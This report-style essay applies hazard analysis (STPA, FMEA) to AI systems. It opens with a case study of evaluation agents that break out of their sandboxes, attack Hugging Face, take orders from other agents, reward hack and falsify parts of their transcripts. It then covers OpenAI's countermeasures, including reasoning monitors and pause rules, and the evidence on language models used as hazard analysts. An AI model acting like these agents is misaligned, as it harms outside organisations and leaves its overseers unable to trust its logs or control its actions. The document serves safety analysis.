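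METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Others refused to take part. One agent hesitated because the target lay outside its task, but carried on after another posted "GO."

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

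OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions online, which is a form of reward hacking. METR, however, concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack, because the agents could already produce the flags. The incident also shows that recognising a test does not always make a model behave better.

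METR and OpenAI also appear to disagree about the records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if METR's transcripts and those logs are separate records, but an analyst should check this before relying on a monitor that reads either.

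METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes. Its own review covered neither the earlier training nor the countermeasures. As for training, OpenAI reports that probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. In one training task, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a high reward.

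### What an analyst could have listed beforehand

It is easy to write a hazard list after an accident. A fair test is to keep only the entries that an analyst could have supported with facts available at the time. Three losses would have been obvious for any test of break-in skills:

- L-1: Damage to another organisation's systems, or a leak of its data
- L-2: Damage to the developer's own systems, or a leak of its data
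- L-3: Evaluation gives a false picture of what the model can do

The matching hazards could have been:

- H-1: Agents under test can reach computers outside their sandboxes [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: Agents in separate runs can exchange information [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-3: Evaluation continues while nobody knows what the agents can reach [L-1, L-2]

The next table gives one unsafe control action for each part of the system that could have prevented the loss, with the evidence for it and when that evidence existed.

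| Unsafe control action | Type | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team starts a run with safeguards off when the sandboxes can reach a service connected to the internet | Given | The design of the test environment, before the first run |
| Agent sends commands to a computer that is not part of its task | Given | The purpose of the test, and many known cases of reward hacking |
| Agent keeps working on a task after permitted methods have run out | Held too long | A warning from ExploitGym's creators that some tasks might be impossible |
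| On-call staff do not stop the run when agents are moving through the internal network | Not given | The alert of 27 June |
| Managers let evaluations resume before anyone has established how the agents communicated | Too early | The observations of late May and the findings of 27 June |

An analyst could have written the first row without knowing of a flaw in the shared service. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. But STPA assumes that a safeguard may fail, so a service that both the agents and the internet can reach already conflicts with the constraint that follows from H-1. The analyst could have asked for a second barrier for that reason alone.

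The last two rows depend on information reaching the right people. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although an internal team had seen such activity in May and responders had described it in June. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this kind of missing feedback, but here it affected a real decision.

Before the event, an analyst could not have named the particular flaws or predicted that Hugging Face would be the target, that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and take orders from one another, or that the agents would guess wrongly about the scorer. A hazard list could still have justified stronger isolation and an earlier stop without these details.

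### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the main model and locked away its weights. The company's longer-term changes fairly closely match the table. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and technical controls block it from reaching the internet, even indirectly. New training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. The company is also defining who can pause an activity and who must approve restarting it.

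Another change extends monitoring of the models' written reasoning to all reinforcement learning training and to all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so this result is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new one. Simpler measures might also have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

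After a severe alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June. The response may still be too slow, because OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the agents. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face and shared the credentials it exposed 29 minutes later. OpenAI is working on systems that would stop an evaluation automatically if staff do not respond.

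## How much unexpected behaviour hazard analysis can anticipate

Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an analyst could have listed agents leaving their sandboxes as a hazard, but could not have predicted the attack itself. The case for hazard analysis of learned components depends on analysts being able to list harmful states without predicting the behaviour that leads to them.

### The argument from listing states

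The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has few harmful states, so an analyst can list them.
2. The causes that can bring about those states are countless, so nobody can list them all.
3. A safeguard tied to a harmful state works whatever the cause.
4. An analyst therefore need not predict a component's behaviour to protect people from it.

For the parcel robot, one harmful state is moving near the top step too fast to stop. The robot might enter this state because its network mistakes a reflection for floor, has learned that short routes earn more reward, or fails in a way nobody has thought of. A closed gate keeps the robot off the stairs whatever the cause.

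The claim that harmful states are few is most plausible for a machine with a narrow physical job. Even then, the list of harmful states is short partly because analysts write broad entries, and the entries depend on where the machine works. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a clinic whose patients have limited mobility, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. Siddique adds that nobody can verify before release that a list is complete, because some omissions are discovered only through incidents, often years later.

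A short list of states doesn't guarantee a short list of dangerous commands. According to Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, the number of possible unsafe control actions grows in proportion to

sensors × controllers × actuators × types of unsafe action

If a system has 5 sensors, 2 controllers and 3 actuators, and each combination of these can be unsafe in 4 ways, there are 120 possibilities to consider. Chen and Fleming had four language models analyse systems described in patents. The models listed about 4 unsafe cases per system when they answered freely, and the average was 111 when a program stepped through the combinations. Many of the 111 may be trivial, but an analyst who stops at 4 has not considered most of them.

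Few people would dispute that the causes of unexpected behaviour are countless, since even the small pedestrian-braking agent has more possible inputs than anyone could check. The weakest premise is that a safeguard works whatever the cause. This is nearly true of a gate, which needs no information about why the robot is moving. It is not true of a monitor that shares a camera with the network, and an agent that can change its own checks may switch a monitor off.

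An analyst therefore can't ignore causes altogether, but can ask whether a particular cause would also disable the safeguard, which is easier than estimating whether that cause will arise. The safeguard is usually simpler than the network, so the analyst can often answer this question from its design. An analyst can often protect people against behaviour that nobody predicted, provided that the harmful state is on the list and the safeguard does not fail for the same reasons as the component.

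### Agents with open-ended actions

The main objection is that there is no natural limit to the commands an agent with a command line could run, and the harm it could do depends on everything the computer can reach. Machine-learning practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) raised a similar doubt. They asked how FMEA or STPA would work for a model with no defined application, or with a great many.

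One response is to analyse the people who control the agent, because they can give only a few commands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does this for an engineer who can shut down a running model. The engineer might fail to shut it down when it has stopped responding to chat messages, wait until it has refused several commands, or shut it down when it is working normally. This list is manageable, but it relies on trouble being visible, so it doesn't cover a model that keeps responding normally while it copies private data.

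A stronger reply is to restrict the agent's permissions until an analyst can list what it can do. The calendar agent in Doshi and colleagues' example has three tools, and checking each for the four types of unsafe control action gives 12 entries. Combinations of actions matter too. An agent with 40 permissions has 780 pairs of them, while one with 10 has only 45, which a team could discuss in a day or two.

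Each restriction makes the agent somewhat less useful. A calendar agent that may send only a fixed template can't explain that the user will be ten minutes late. A coding agent without internet access can't download a library it needs. A team under pressure may add exceptions, and every exception makes the list longer again. The loss of usefulness varies from task to task, so developers should measure it by running the same tasks with and without the restriction.

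If users insist on an agent that can do anything, the analyst has only broad measures such as isolation, monitoring and an emergency stop. These may still prevent a loss, but nobody can list everything they would have to withstand.

### A controlled comparison of three methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to write a joint list of software safety requirements.

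| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA was 12 percentage points more effective than FMEA and 21 points more effective than fault trees. In relative terms, it was 36 per cent more effective than FMEA and 92 per cent more effective than fault trees. However, STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA. Per hour of work, STPA achieved about 23 percentage points of effectiveness, FMEA 21 and fault trees 16, so the extra time may explain much of STPA's lead over FMEA.

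The measure of effectiveness is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers divided the number of requirements each method produced by the total from all three. The three average shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement produced by two methods was counted twice in the total. If so, the experiment compared the lengths of the lists, not the proportion of necessary requirements each method found. It also counted a trivial requirement as much as one that could prevent a death.

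The averages come from only nine lists, three for each method. None of the systems had a learned component, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about neural networks or reinforcement learning agents. It does suggest that beginners who use STPA on conventional software write more requirements, of slightly more kinds, if they have the time.

### What practitioners thought

In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the machine-learning industry about their first impressions of STPA and FMEA. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the practitioner for ten minutes.

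The participants thought that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. They noticed that FMEA does not systematically cover how people interact with a model. STPA does, but some worried that its control loops would oversimplify social effects. They also found it hard to decide where a system ends and to divide a large model into separate functions.

Many participants expected their employers to be the greater obstacle, because companies reward teams for launching products. One product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at." Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before adopting it.

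These first impressions, from people without expertise in safety engineering, are evidence about whether companies would use the methods, not about how many hazards the methods would find. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. They argue that analysing software that classifies people by gender might make the software slightly safer, but would not address the objection to automating such a judgement.

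### Why a longer list is weak evidence

Several comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods compared. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite one in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA and a standard aircraft safety process to a wheel brake, and reported that STPA found hazards the other process had omitted. DeepSTPA's developers rated their method as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA. Both groups may be right, but developers know their own method best, choose the example and decide what counts as a hazard. They may also be less likely to publish a comparison that favours another method.

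Counting hazards is also a problem because analysts can list the same danger as one entry or several. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied radiotherapy planning software. An earlier team had already listed the failure "necessary physics QA [quality assurance] not performed." Nair and colleagues added "QA step bypassed" as a new failure and gave it their highest risk score. They count it as new because it has a different cause: users assume that the software or a colleague has done the checks. Another team could reasonably have merged the two.

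Analysts also differ from one another. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, because they divide it differently, work at different levels of detail and have seen different failures. This is plausible, but Siddique gives no measurement to support it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFARI* that two engineers agreed on about 90 per cent of a large set of automotive hazard analyses. However, those engineers were reviewing existing entries after training on common definitions. Two people writing an analysis from scratch have much more room to disagree.

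Comparing hazard lists from different analysts can give a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one analyst lists 30 hazards, another independently lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second analyst found 18 of the first analyst's 30, or 60 per cent. If the second analyst found the same share of all hazards, the total is 24 / 0.6, or 40. The two lists together contain 36, so about 4 are missing. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to miss the same hazards, which is likely if they trained together.

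Comparing an analysis with later incidents would be a better test than counting its entries. The team would keep a dated copy of the analysis from before release. Someone who did not work on the analysis would then check each incident and near miss against that copy, and record whether it included the hazardous state, whether it included the cause, and whether the planned safeguard worked.

Suppose 20 events occur, and the analysis had listed the state in 17 of them but the cause in only 6. If the safeguards worked in 15 of the 17, that would be good evidence for the argument from listing states. If they worked only in the 6 whose cause was listed, the premise that safeguards work regardless of cause would be false for that system.

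This test is slow because serious incidents are rare. Siddique notes that companies usually keep incident records private because of liability and intellectual property. The hazard entries also have to be specific, because an entry such as "system behaves unsafely" would match every incident.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft a hazard analysis in minutes. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried using ChatGPT for STPA and found it too unreliable to work alone, but thought it might outperform human experts in a carefully designed collaboration. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, did not apply systems thinking or build on their own earlier answers.

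A hazard analysis drafted by a language model can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on writing HAZOP worksheets from a diagram of pipes and instruments. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Most of the safeguards they suggested were procedures, which are among the weakest kinds.

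Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 cases from industrial projects, all involving a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models were good at naming the people at risk but much worse at describing how the accident would unfold, where the best average score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low score fits poorly with the researchers' statement that the models generally did well at describing hazardous events. The models often left out bends, slippery surfaces and surrounding traffic.

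The models also rated risk badly. At best, they got 53 per cent of the final safety ratings right, and a few simple hand-written rules did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of hazards they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures from 15 to 41 per cent.

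Omissions and inventions tend to trade off against each other. Chen and Fleming measured both when models listed the components of a system, which an analyst needs before looking for unsafe control actions:

| Procedure | Real components that the models found | Listed components that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 66% | 57% |
| Four prompts, with the lists merged | 92% | 17% |
| Four prompts, then four rounds of checking | 81% | 74% |

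Even the last procedure missed almost one component in five, and such omissions compound when components are combined. If a model finds 81 per cent of the sensors, of the controllers and of the actuators, a program that steps through every combination of the listed components will cover only 0.81³, or about 53 per cent, of the real combinations.

Models can nevertheless suggest failures that experts have missed. Nair and colleagues used four models to suggest failures in the radiotherapy software, which experts had analysed twice before. Of 190 suggestions, 67 were duplicates and 44 were too vague, implausible or irrelevant. The other 79 were new, though the experts rated only 3 of them above the high-risk threshold from an earlier study. The models overestimated the risk, giving an average risk priority number of 110 compared with the experts' 36. No second team spent the same time looking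 for new failures without a model, so some of the gain may have come from simply looking again.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores may be out of date. How people use a model's draft also matters. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a model need not be very reliable, because a hazard escapes only if both the person and the model miss it. If the person misses 20 per cent of hazards and the model misses 30 per cent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. But this calculation assumes that their misses are independent, and shared causes make the result too low, as they do for a network and its monitor. If the model misses half of the person's missed hazards for the same reason, and 30 per cent of the rest, the figure is 13 per cent.

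Reading the model's answer first can make people think less independently. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which covered general questions rather than hazard analysis, people who saw a model's wrong answers adopted them more often than not. Siddique models the same concern mathematically for safety work, assuming that a person alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and an AI finds 65 per cent. In this model, the two together find 68 per cent if the person starts from the AI's draft, but 90 per cent if the person writes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps.

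Siddique chose the values behind these results for illustration, so the results do not measure the size of the effect. The advice still takes little effort to follow, and it matches the order of work on the radiotherapy software, where the experts' analyses came before the models' suggestions.

### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

Software that uses a language model to analyse hazards can contribute to an accident, for example by omitting a hazard or citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes applying STPA to the tool. The controllers include the model, the programs that check its output and the engineer on call. The unsafe control actions include sending out a report with unresolved errors and letting a tampered system description influence the analysis.

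From this analysis they derived 21 principles for the content of an analysis and 8 for running the tool. Their tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a listed command, but the model can still leave a controller off the list. Across three conventional systems, the five models' average output still ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

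Tetteh and colleagues tested the principles with 20 requests they wrote to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfidence. Adding the 21 content principles to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no real difference.

Their evidence that a tool can discover its own hazards is less clear. Two strong models that analysed the tool's design produced text matching all 8 operating principles, while a weaker pair matched 3. But the weaker pair had matched 6 when its prompt contained no principles. The researchers also report that an earlier result, in which the full set of principles raised the score, did not recur in a controlled repeat. They scored the text using keyword patterns they wrote themselves. The study shows that the principles can prevent some bad habits in a draft, but it did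 not test whether the resulting hazard lists are more complete.

### Signs of a sound analysis

Siddique warns assessors that two FMEA tables can look identical when one records careful human reasoning and the other an AI draft that people accepted without looking further. A reviewer can look for these signs of real work:

- Each hazard is a state that someone could measure, and the analysis specifies where the system will operate and who will be nearby.
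- The reviewer can pick any serious hazard and follow it to a command, a sequence of causes, a requirement and a test result.
- The analysis changed something, such as the design, the training data or the operating limits.
- Every hazard that could kill has a safeguard that works when the network is wrong, and the team tested that safeguard on cases where the network had failed.
- Test reports count a run as a failure if the system entered a hazardous state, even if nothing was damaged. The forest drone's results did not.
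- At least two people made their own lists before comparing them, and the team recorded their disagreements.
- If a language model helped, the records show what people had listed before they saw its output, and which of its suggestions they rejected.
- The list has dated additions from after release, prompted by incidents, near misses or retraining.
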